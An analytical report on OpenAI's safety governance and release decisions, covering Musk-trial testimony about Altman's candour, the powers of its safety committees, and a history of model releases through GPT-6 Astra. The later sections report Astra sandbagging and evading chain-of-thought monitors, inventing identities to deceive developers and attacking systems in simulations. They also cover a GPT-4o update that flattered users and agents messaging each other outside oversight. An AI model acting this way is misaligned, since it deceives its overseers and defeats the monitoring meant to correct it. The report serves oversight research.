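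The testimony suggests that safety review was one of several subjects on which the directors thought Altman had misled them. Field lists it alongside his ownership stake in OpenAI's startup fund and the release of products such as ChatGPT. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the India deployment as one of the "red flags" behind Altman's dismissal. The directors seem to have worried mainly that they could not supervise someone whose reports they could not trust, a concern that could be justified even if every model OpenAI had released was safe.

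The directors may not have checked the GPT-4 Turbo allegation thoroughly. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear", so Altman probably had no chance to answer it. In the memo, Sutskever suggested several people the directors could talk to, but he testified that he did not know whether anyone had contacted them. Looking back, he called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced. The directors did speak to Murati directly instead of relying only on her screenshots at second hand. They should also have asked Kwon, but there is no good evidence that they did.

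### Schizer's opinion

Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on how nonprofits should govern themselves. Schizer had no first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's decisions. Molo described facts he expected to prove at trial and asked Schizer what would follow if they were true.

Schizer was asked about a claim that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. He replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model later proved safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. In his view, safety was central to OpenAI's mission, and directors needed complete and reliable information from their chief executive.

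The principle is sensible, but half of the assumption behind it was probably wrong. In testimony the jury had watched the day before, Murati said that GPT-4 Turbo did go through the DSB. That leaves a false statement by the chief executive about a review that then took place. Schizer might well have condemned that too, since he objected separately to directors receiving unreliable information, but it is less serious than the charge he was responding to.

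Molo also asked about complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without going through safety review. "If the CEO is withholding that information, it's a big problem," Schizer said, according to Business Insider. This answer is also conditional, and it remains unclear when Altman learned of the India test.

Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case so far. When a lawyer for Microsoft pressed him on his ignorance of AI technology, he replied that he didn't need to understand AI to know what directors owe their nonprofit. That seems right, but it means he could not help the jury decide whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review.

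### OpenAI's case

Altman testified on 12 May. Molo opened his cross-examination by asking whether he was "completely trustworthy", and Altman answered, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He acknowledged having heard that business associates called him deceptive. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner against him, and that he maintained he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Neither outlet reports him giving his own version of the conversation with Murati. Any defendant, truthful or not, would be expected to claim to be honest, so his general claim does little to rebut her specific account.

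Murati's testimony helped OpenAI more. She testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She complained that he had been "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that this made a hard job harder. OpenAI could fairly argue that the main witness to the GPT-4 Turbo dispute did not regard it as a safety failure. That is a good answer to the claim that Altman put the public at risk, but it doesn't show that what he told Murati was true.

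Murati had been unhappy with Altman's management for some time. In a document from September 2022, which Field describes, she complained of constant panic and changing priorities, and asked him to come to her directly when he was unsure how things were going. The document shows that she had raised her concerns with Altman himself more than a year before his dismissal, though a sceptic could say that her grievance made her too ready to mistake confusion for a lie.

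Murati's behaviour after Altman's dismissal is harder to reconcile with her complaints. She was the first to sign a letter in which more than 750 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and she asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for a public statement of support for the OpenAI team. She testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She said OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Toner said scathingly that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow, without realising that "she was the wind".

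Murati may have thought the collapse of the company would be worse than keeping a chief executive she did not fully trust. Campbell gave a similar reason for signing a letter in favour of Altman's return. Whatever Murati's reason, her inconsistency was over what to do about Altman, so it is only weak evidence against her account of what he had told her.

OpenAI also argued that Musk was using the suit to damage a competitor to his own company, xAI. This is plausible, and it is a good reason to distrust how his lawyers framed the evidence, such as the claim that GPT-4 Turbo had no review. It gives less reason to doubt Murati, who by then ran a competitor to both companies and had little reason to help Musk.

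The main claims sort as follows:

| Claim | Who made it | How they knew | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman told Murati that the legal department had exempted the model from DSB review | Murati | First-hand | No specific denial reported |
| Kwon's version differed from Altman's | Murati | First-hand on what Kwon told her; second-hand on the department's advice | OpenAI's lawyer questioned Kwon's title at the time |
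| Altman's statement was a lie | Sutskever, in his memo | Second-hand, from Murati | Yes; Altman says he is honest, and a misunderstanding is possible |
| GPT-4 Turbo went through the DSB | Murati | First-hand; she arranged it | Yes; Molo contended that there was no review |
| Altman claimed clearance for GPT-4 Turbo before a launch in India | McCauley, as Business Insider reported it | Second-hand | Probably a mix-up with the 2022 test |
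| The directors could not trust what Altman told them | Toner and McCauley | First-hand | Yes; Altman says he is trustworthy |

### The verdict

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Michigan Public (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit for suing was three years and that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The jury also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

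The court therefore made no finding about GPT-4 Turbo or the DSB, so OpenAI's win is not evidence that Altman told Murati the truth. Even if Musk had sued in time, the court might not have made such a finding, because the jurors would have been deciding whether the defendants had misused a charity. They could have done that without saying whether they believed Murati.

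## Who can approve or delay a release at OpenAI today?

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model. The SSC can delay or halt the release, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI wrote these rules after the disputes over GPT-4. It published the first *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, a month after the directors dismissed Altman, and the version in use dates from April 2025. Most of the text dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had not yet published its planned rewrite when it rated Astra Critical in September 2026.

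### How a decision reaches the chief executive

Safety staff test the model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews their reports and makes a recommendation, and management accepts or rejects it. SAG has more control over the start of this process than the end. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, SAG makes the final decision when it is unclear whether a model needs review. It also approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, so it has a say in what staff test for.

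The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as significant changes to an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning, if the earlier safety reports no longer apply. A rule like this would probably have covered the GPT-4 fine-tuning feature that Toner found had not been approved.

OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) as a cross-functional group of its own leaders. Management appoints the members and the chair, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. One management appointee could therefore decide what SAG advises.

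OpenAI doesn't explain why management is allowed to decide without SAG. A reasonable argument is that one identifiable person should answer for a release, and that an advisory group should not be able to block one by failing to reach a view. But this arrangement makes SAG's influence depend on management wanting its advice. Staff provide a modest check because any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, and could find out if management overruled SAG.

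SAG also considers what other developers have released. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, as long as it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival. This makes some sense because withholding an ability that anyone can get elsewhere prevents little harm, but it also makes a competitor's carelessness a reason for reviewers to approve a model.

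SAG has no written safeguard standard to apply to a model rated Critical. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, objected that OpenAI rated Astra Critical without first updating the framework, and was improvising safeguards "at the moment of need". The criticism is fair, though management can also tighten safeguards before new rules are written. For example, Constantin reported that OpenAI in August required new monitoring for its most capable reinforcement learning runs, which took roughly 20% more computing.

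### What changed after 2023

The board can still reverse decisions. The sentence that gives it this power is essentially the same in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and the 2025 version. The information directors receive without asking for it has changed more.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Power over decisions | Board can reverse them | Board can reverse them |
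| Information for directors | Monthly reports, plus documents "without needing to proactively ask" | SSC gets "visibility into processes" and can require reports |
| Appointments to SAG | Management, in consultation with the board | Management |
| Who gathers the evidence | Preparedness team | No named team |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results, which the board could request | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are available |
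| Condition for release | Risk of "medium" or below after safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

Under the 2023 rules, SAG's chair sent each case to management and shared it with the board, so directors could read SAG's advice without relying on an executive to pass it on. This might have helped with the problem Toner and McCauley described. Under the 2025 rules, directors may see that advice only if they know enough to ask for it.

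The practical difference may be smaller than the text suggests. When OpenAI reorganised the SSC in September 2024, it promised the committee regular reports on the company's technical assessments and on monitoring after release. If the committee receives those reports, the directors have lost little. But OpenAI made that promise in a blog post and left it out of the rules it later wrote.

OpenAI gave several reasons for the 2025 revision. It could now improve and release models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up. It also dropped what it called a "flawed approach", in which staff reran the capability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on. This was an improvement because a model that refuses a tester's questions may still answer an attacker who knows how to get around the refusals. OpenAI also replaced yearly safety drills with continuous adversarial testing.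 None of these reasons explains why directors should automatically receive less information.

Management also controls changes to the *Preparedness Framework*. SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. In September 2024 OpenAI wrote that an integrated safety framework, with criteria for launching models, would be "approved by the Safety and Security Committee" (SSC). It may have meant a different document, but the 2025 *Preparedness Framework* does not require the SSC's approval. In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal compliance. OpenAI presents material updates of that document to the SSC "for oversight", which is weaker than approval.

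### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC on 28 May 2024, shortly after it began training a new frontier model. Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board, led the committee, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior staff also joined, including Pachocki and the heads of preparedness, safety systems and alignment science. After Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June, six of the ten members worked for OpenAI.

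The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board. Including staff made some sense for that job, because they knew how the processes worked, but it would have been a poor way to supervise management.

In September 2024 OpenAI adopted the SSC's recommendations, including one to make the SSC an independent oversight committee. Altman, Taylor and the staff members left the committee. Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. The SSC became much more independent but lost most of its technical knowledge, since Kolter was the only AI researcher among the four.

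Paul Christiano joined two years later. If nobody else has left or joined since 2024, the SSC now has five members: Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and Christiano.

### What the attorneys general added

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a business with a public mission in its charter. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had reviewed the plan. They agreed not to object in return for conditions on how OpenAI would govern safety.

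Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so management cannot overcome an objection by showing that a model passed its tests.

The parties wrote that the SSC "has and will continue to have" this authority, which suggests that OpenAI did not consider it new. But the 2025 wording settles the earlier doubt about whether the SSC needs the full board to delay a release, because it gives the power to the committee itself. OpenAI has also now made this commitment to a state official who can go to court.

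The agreement also keeps the SSC in the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, these directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders", so a director who wants to delay a profitable model doesn't have to justify the delay to investors.

As chair of the SSC, Kolter must sit on the Foundation's board and cannot sit on the company's, but he can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He receives the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they are given on AI safety and security. The terms with Delaware are similar, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. This access should make it harder for executives to tell the company's directors one thing and the SSC another, though it helps less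 if executives withhold information from both.

Delaware also required the Foundation to have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI had a year to comply. Delaware Public Media (2025) described the condition as adding two independent members to the SSC, but according to the attorney general's summary, the two only have to sit on the Foundation's board.

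Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, planned to monitor OpenAI every quarter alongside California's office, and said she would sue if she had to. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute over California's agreement with OpenAI, which the company cannot end without the state's written consent. The agreement requires OpenAI to give advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, but does not expressly let the state veto them. California can also hire experts at OpenAI's expense for corporate transactions such as a change of control, but not for model releases. The two offices would probably notice if OpenAI formally weakened the SSC, but are much less likely to notice if the committee read a safety report too quickly.

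### Does silence count as consent?

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive's decision stands unless the board of directors reverses it. The 2023 version illustrates this with an imaginary model that poses a high risk of manipulating people. In the example, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) proposes safeguards, management agrees, and the board "does not overrule the decision". The directors receive the documents but never vote. The 2025 version also requires no board vote, and it sets no waiting period in which directors could object.

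The California agreement may have changed this. It provides for a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right normally means that the company must wait for a yes. But "effective" could also mean that the SSC can block anything it objects to, in which case the company could still proceed if the SSC said nothing. The right must be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but OpenAI had not described that practice in any detail, so this doesn't help outsiders much.

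The contract would probably answer the question. OpenAI had to give it to California's attorney general, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain was still asking the company to publish the relevant wording. Kolter mentioned a "final review" of models when he testified at the Musk trial, so the SSC probably sees at least some of them before release.

It is also unclear whether management could release a model before briefing the committee, though nothing in the *Preparedness Framework* prevents it. OpenAI promised in 2024 that company leaders would brief the SSC on safety tests for "major model releases", but it did not define "major" or say that the briefing had to come before the release. Management could therefore classify a model as a minor update, and the committee might learn about it at the same time as the public. The DSB's review process had a similar weakness, since Altman reportedly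 told Murati that GPT-4 Turbo could skip it.

An objection raised after release can still lead OpenAI to withdraw a model that customers use through its servers, but it can do very little once OpenAI has published the weights, because people will already have copied them.

### Who prepares the papers

The evidence passes through the staff who ran the tests and through SAG before company leaders brief the SSC. Some of these steps are unavoidable, because outsiders would struggle to interpret tests they did not run. But a concern can get lost at each step, even if no one means to hide it.

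The framework allows SAG to ask independent experts to assess the evidence but does not require it. The SSC's direct contact with the safety and security teams may be its best protection against selective briefings, if staff feel free to be blunt.

The dismissals in October 2026 are worrying because the SSC needs the kind of evidence that Wang and Korbak worked on. According to Korbak and colleagues, Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Korbak had helped investigate why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. If their former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns, as the three wrote, the papers the committee receives could become more reassuring without the models being any safer.

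The Hugging Face breach shows how much can happen below the level of the SSC. Not For Private Gain reports that an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 that AI agents on separate tasks were communicating through an improvised message board, but did not understand how serious this was. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The SSC oversees development as well as deployment, so it could have intervened if it had known, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told it. OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee the investigation.

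In November 2026 OpenAI began placing outside assessors inside the company. The first were Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors could give the SSC a second opinion on what management tells it, and would be most useful if they reported to the committee directly.

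### Expertise, staff and time

Christiano's appointment makes the SSC considerably more expert, and he is unlikely to be complacent. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He was encouraged that the other SSC members took these issues seriously, but he wanted outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

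The committee probably has too little time and staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI may have such staff and not have announced them, but that is less likely because the Foundation's hires for grantmaking and general operations are public.

The SSC can get help from the company's staff. Under the California agreement, the company must provide the Foundation with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the final say if they disagree. Borrowed employees would know OpenAI's systems well, but they would be reviewing their colleagues' work and might expect to return to their old teams, so the committee would be better off with at least a few people of its own.

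### Directors on both boards

Some of the people who serve on both the Foundation's board and the company's also sit on the SSC. If Christiano's arrival is the only change to the committee since 2024, three of its five members serve on both boards.

OpenAI says the duties of directors who serve on both boards do not conflict, because the company's board must also put the mission first on safety. These directors must take annual training on those duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The overlap also has practical benefits, since a director who hears about a product plan at a company meeting can raise a safety problem long before the launch.

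The mission-first rule is a real protection, but directors can't easily ignore what a delay would cost. They may have approved a revenue plan that depends on the model they are now judging. The rule also applies only to "safety and security" issues, and OpenAI has not published how it interprets that phrase. A decision to launch in March instead of May could be treated as either a safety issue or ordinary business.

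Not For Private Gain raised another concern about David Vélez and Robin Vince, who recently joined both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. This matters mainly for the full board's power to reverse a release, since the two directors might want the new model for their own businesses. The campaign also complained that OpenAI had not named a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment in September 2026 seems to have met that requirement, about a month before the deadline.

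OpenAI has not published the 2024 board resolution that sets out the SSC's authority, so the committee's voting rule is unknown. If the committee decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano could halt a release only if they persuaded at least one colleague who also sits on the company's board.

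## What is known about how OpenAI's release decisions were made?

OpenAI has published a lot about the tests behind its recent releases but little about who approved them. It has said that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviewed o1, and in some system cards it credits the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) with judging how dangerous a model was. When it describes the final decision, it usually writes only "we". Under its rules, that should mean the chief executive or a designee, but the rules alone don't show who actually decided.

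| Decision | Known participants | Known timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Leaders set the date; approver unknown | About a week of catastrophic-risk tests | Released |
| o1, September 2024 | SSC and full board reviewed it | Unknown | Released |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Released without a system card |
| o3, April 2025 | SAG judged its capabilities; approver unknown | Under a week for some testers | Released |
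| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers had doubts; approver unknown | Unknown | Released, then withdrawn |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | Altman announced the delay | Several more weeks of testing | Delayed, then released |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Approver unknown | Four weeks from first warning to release | Released with limits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Head of safety systems gave the reasons | Unknown | Withheld |
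| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Released |

### GPT-4o and o1

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, five months after publishing its first *Preparedness Framework*. In July, the *Washington Post* cited three anonymous people familiar with the matter in reporting that leaders had fixed the launch date in advance and that safety staff had then squeezed their tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. One of the three complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

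OpenAI did not really dispute the newspaper's account of a week of testing. A member of its preparedness team, also unnamed in the article, thought the tests were sufficient but said this was not the best way to do them. Held, OpenAI's spokeswoman, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. The week covered only part of the testing. OpenAI said more than 70 outside experts had probed GPT-4o for weaknesses, and some of them probably started before that week.

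OpenAI might well have made the same decision with more time. Its system card, published almost three months after the launch, rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in the other categories, and the rules at the time allowed OpenAI to release a medium-risk model. The worse problem is that leaders had apparently committed to a date before they had the results, which made it harder for SAG or anyone else to ask for a delay. The SSC could not have helped, because OpenAI only created it two weeks after the launch.

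The committee's first known case was o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI released an early version on 12 September 2024. Four days later, in the post announcing the committee's reorganisation, OpenAI wrote that the SSC and the full board had reviewed o1's safety assessment. Altman and the staff members had belonged to the committee until then, so most of the people who reviewed o1 probably worked for OpenAI. This makes the review much weaker evidence of independent oversight than it first appears.

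OpenAI had rated o1 a medium risk for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and any higher rating would have ruled out a release. The committee therefore had something to discuss, but the company did not describe any question or objection from a member.

### Less testing time and a missing system card

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine a new model, down from months previously. Some had less than a week with o3. OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4, and one person who took part said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

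OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had struck "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a fair defence for tests that a computer can run and score, but a much weaker one for expert testing, because people need time to learn how to get the most out of an unfamiliar model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, noted that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time and with fairly simple tools.

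The o3 release is one of the few for which OpenAI named a reviewer. OpenAI wrote in the system card that its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had reviewed the results and determined that the model did not reach the High level in any field. That determination largely settled which safeguards the rules required. Somebody in management still had to approve the release, but OpenAI didn't identify that person.

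Two days before releasing o3, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a system card. Heidecke later argued that it was no more capable than o3 and introduced no new ways of using a model. If he was right, a lighter review was reasonable. But without a system card to check for evidence, outsiders had to take the exemption largely on trust.

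It is unknown who decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Under the version of the *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI published the day after GPT-4.1's release, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) settles unclear cases. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo also started with a claim that a new version of an existing model could skip a step, so it would be useful to know whether anyone outside the product teams checked the decision about GPT-4.1.

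### The update that flattered users

OpenAI's most candid account of a single release decision is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains what went wrong with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update, released on 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive behaviour. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later and published the explanation the following week.

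The update did well in automated tests before launch. OpenAI also gave it to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version (an A/B test), and those with the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They objected to the tone and style and did not specifically identify flattery. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured flattery.

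OpenAI gave more weight to favourable metrics than to people's vague complaint, and later called this "the wrong call". In November 2025 the *New York Times* gave a similar account, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's personality had raised the doubts but lost the argument because of the metrics.

The A/B test results were also less independent of the update's training than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. A/B tests also measure what users like, at least in the short term, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on them.

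OpenAI did not attribute the decision to SAG or the SSC. An update to an existing model would probably not have counted as a "major" release, so the SSC may have heard about it only afterwards. The most important result was OpenAI's promise to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if they were hard to measure and A/B tests looked good. OpenAI gave reasons of this kind when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026.

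### The delayed open-weight model

In July 2025 Altman postponed a model whose weights OpenAI planned to let anyone download. The launch was due the following week, and OpenAI had already put it off once, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Altman wrote that the company needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

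OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in early August. By then it had reported an unusually demanding test in which its staff trained the model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and cyberattacks. According to the model card, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed the results and concluded that even this version did not reach the High capability threshold. This is decent evidence of careful review, though it isn't clear whether SAG asked for the delay or Altman decided on it first.

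### Has the SSC ever stopped a release?

Kolter, who chairs the SSC, declined in November 2025 to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, explaining that its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). The attorneys general had just made the committee's oversight a condition of OpenAI's restructuring.

He was more open about the committee's powers and concerns. He said it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", which is more modest than a power to halt releases. The committee's agenda included weapons, catastrophes, and the effects of chatbots on users' mental health.

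There are good reasons to keep the committee's discussions private. Members may speak more bluntly if they don't expect their remarks to be published, and publishing a discussion of a security flaw could help attackers. But these reasons hardly apply to the number of releases the committee has delayed, which Kolter could have given without naming a model.

His refusal is therefore weak evidence either way. He may have wanted to avoid a headline saying the committee had never stopped anything, or OpenAI may have wanted to avoid questions about which model it had stopped. Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" or "just be the words on paper", and that nobody outside could yet tell which. Calvin is a critic of OpenAI, which had served him with a subpoena at home, but he was fairly positive about Kolter's appointment.

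Later statements from members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) have not settled the matter. The "final review" that Kolter mentioned at the Musk trial could be a formality. Christiano wanted outsiders to judge OpenAI by results they could verify, but the SSC has not disclosed any such results.

### How OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra

Of OpenAI's release decisions, the one about Astra appears to be the best documented. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on experts' opinions. Axios reported this the same day in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

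OpenAI deserves credit for acting quickly on an inconvenient conclusion while still uncertain, when its reviewers could have waited for more tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and extended automatic monitoring to all agentic uses of the model, including training. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra.

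OpenAI was partly reacting to the Hugging Face break-in. It learned of the attack only a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026), and later deactivated the unreleased model that had played a key role. Astra was not involved. Altman presented the slowdown as a matter of principle, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a sign that Astra was misaligned. That was probably wrong, since OpenAI soon described Astra as its most aligned model so far.

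#### The evidence of danger

By 1 September OpenAI was confident that Astra had reached Critical, and the evidence it gave in *Path to Astra* was strong. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether an AI can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs the code of web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

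Experts then tried Astra on well-protected software. It built an attack that, when a browser opened a file, escaped the barrier isolating web pages and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

#### The evidence for release

OpenAI had to guard against criminals misusing Astra and against Astra itself taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. To limit misuse, it trained the model to resist jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some requests still got through, but the cases were deliberately hard and OpenAI had other defences. It screened conversations for signs of abuse, applied stricter limits to suspicious accounts and at first offered advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers.

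For the second danger, staff used a honeypot, a tempting target that no honest participant should touch. They took the hardest tasks from the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and checked whether the model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

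Internal use gave reviewers another source of evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it, followed by a period of restricted use. Monitors could alert a person, who could then stop the model's work. OpenAI based its customer monitoring on this system, so it had at least tried an important safeguard before relying on it in public.

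The main weakness is that OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient for release before it had finished its last tests. When it did so on 1 September, it was still carrying out "a new wave of red-teaming", or simulated attacks. It released Astra two days later and by then described new rounds of automated attacks as done. A bad result could still have stopped the launch, but OpenAI had already told customers to expect the model soon. Reviewers would have been better placed if the company had waited for the results before announcing its conclusion.

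#### The objection OpenAI accepted

Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, and Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told it to underperform, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. It could also sometimes evade them during sabotage.

OpenAI disclosed the decline on the day of release. The company called it serious, and Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI would need to strengthen its monitoring, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI released the model anyway, mainly because testers had told Astra to evade the monitors, and because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol when nobody told it to. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was hiding its reasoning in innocent-looking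 text, and thought the model could probably evade monitors only on tasks that needed little reasoning.

This argument is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the alignment tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, and reading its chain of thought is one of the best ways to find out whether it has recognised one. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to say more about this, adding that an absence of failures in testing "does not establish reliability across settings". Reviewers should have had that caveat before the release, and perhaps they did.

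On 28 September Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), Astra had invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security warnings. Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. The institute's Robert Kirk still found the result concerning, partly because Astra also attacked targets that it had described as real.

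These results suggest that OpenAI's own tests had detected only part of the problem, and that the reviewers thought Astra was better aligned than they would have thought a month later. They don't prove that OpenAI was wrong to release the model.

#### Who approved it?

OpenAI names no decision-maker in *Path to Astra* or in the overview it published at launch. SAG very probably recommended the Critical rating, since it made the equivalent judgement about o3. The SSC was probably briefed because this was the first model at that level, but there is no public evidence of what it was told or when.

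The scale of the initial release is also a little unclear. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that access would at first be limited to businesses, while OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had "broadly deployed". Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported that only the advanced cyber features would be restricted. Whoever approved the release attached conditions, which is a better sign of deliberation than unconditional approval. The limits also had a downside for OpenAI, which expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work.

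### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI decided against releasing the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the decision on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI might not have disclosed the decision without the newspaper's report, so it may have withheld other models without outsiders hearing about them.

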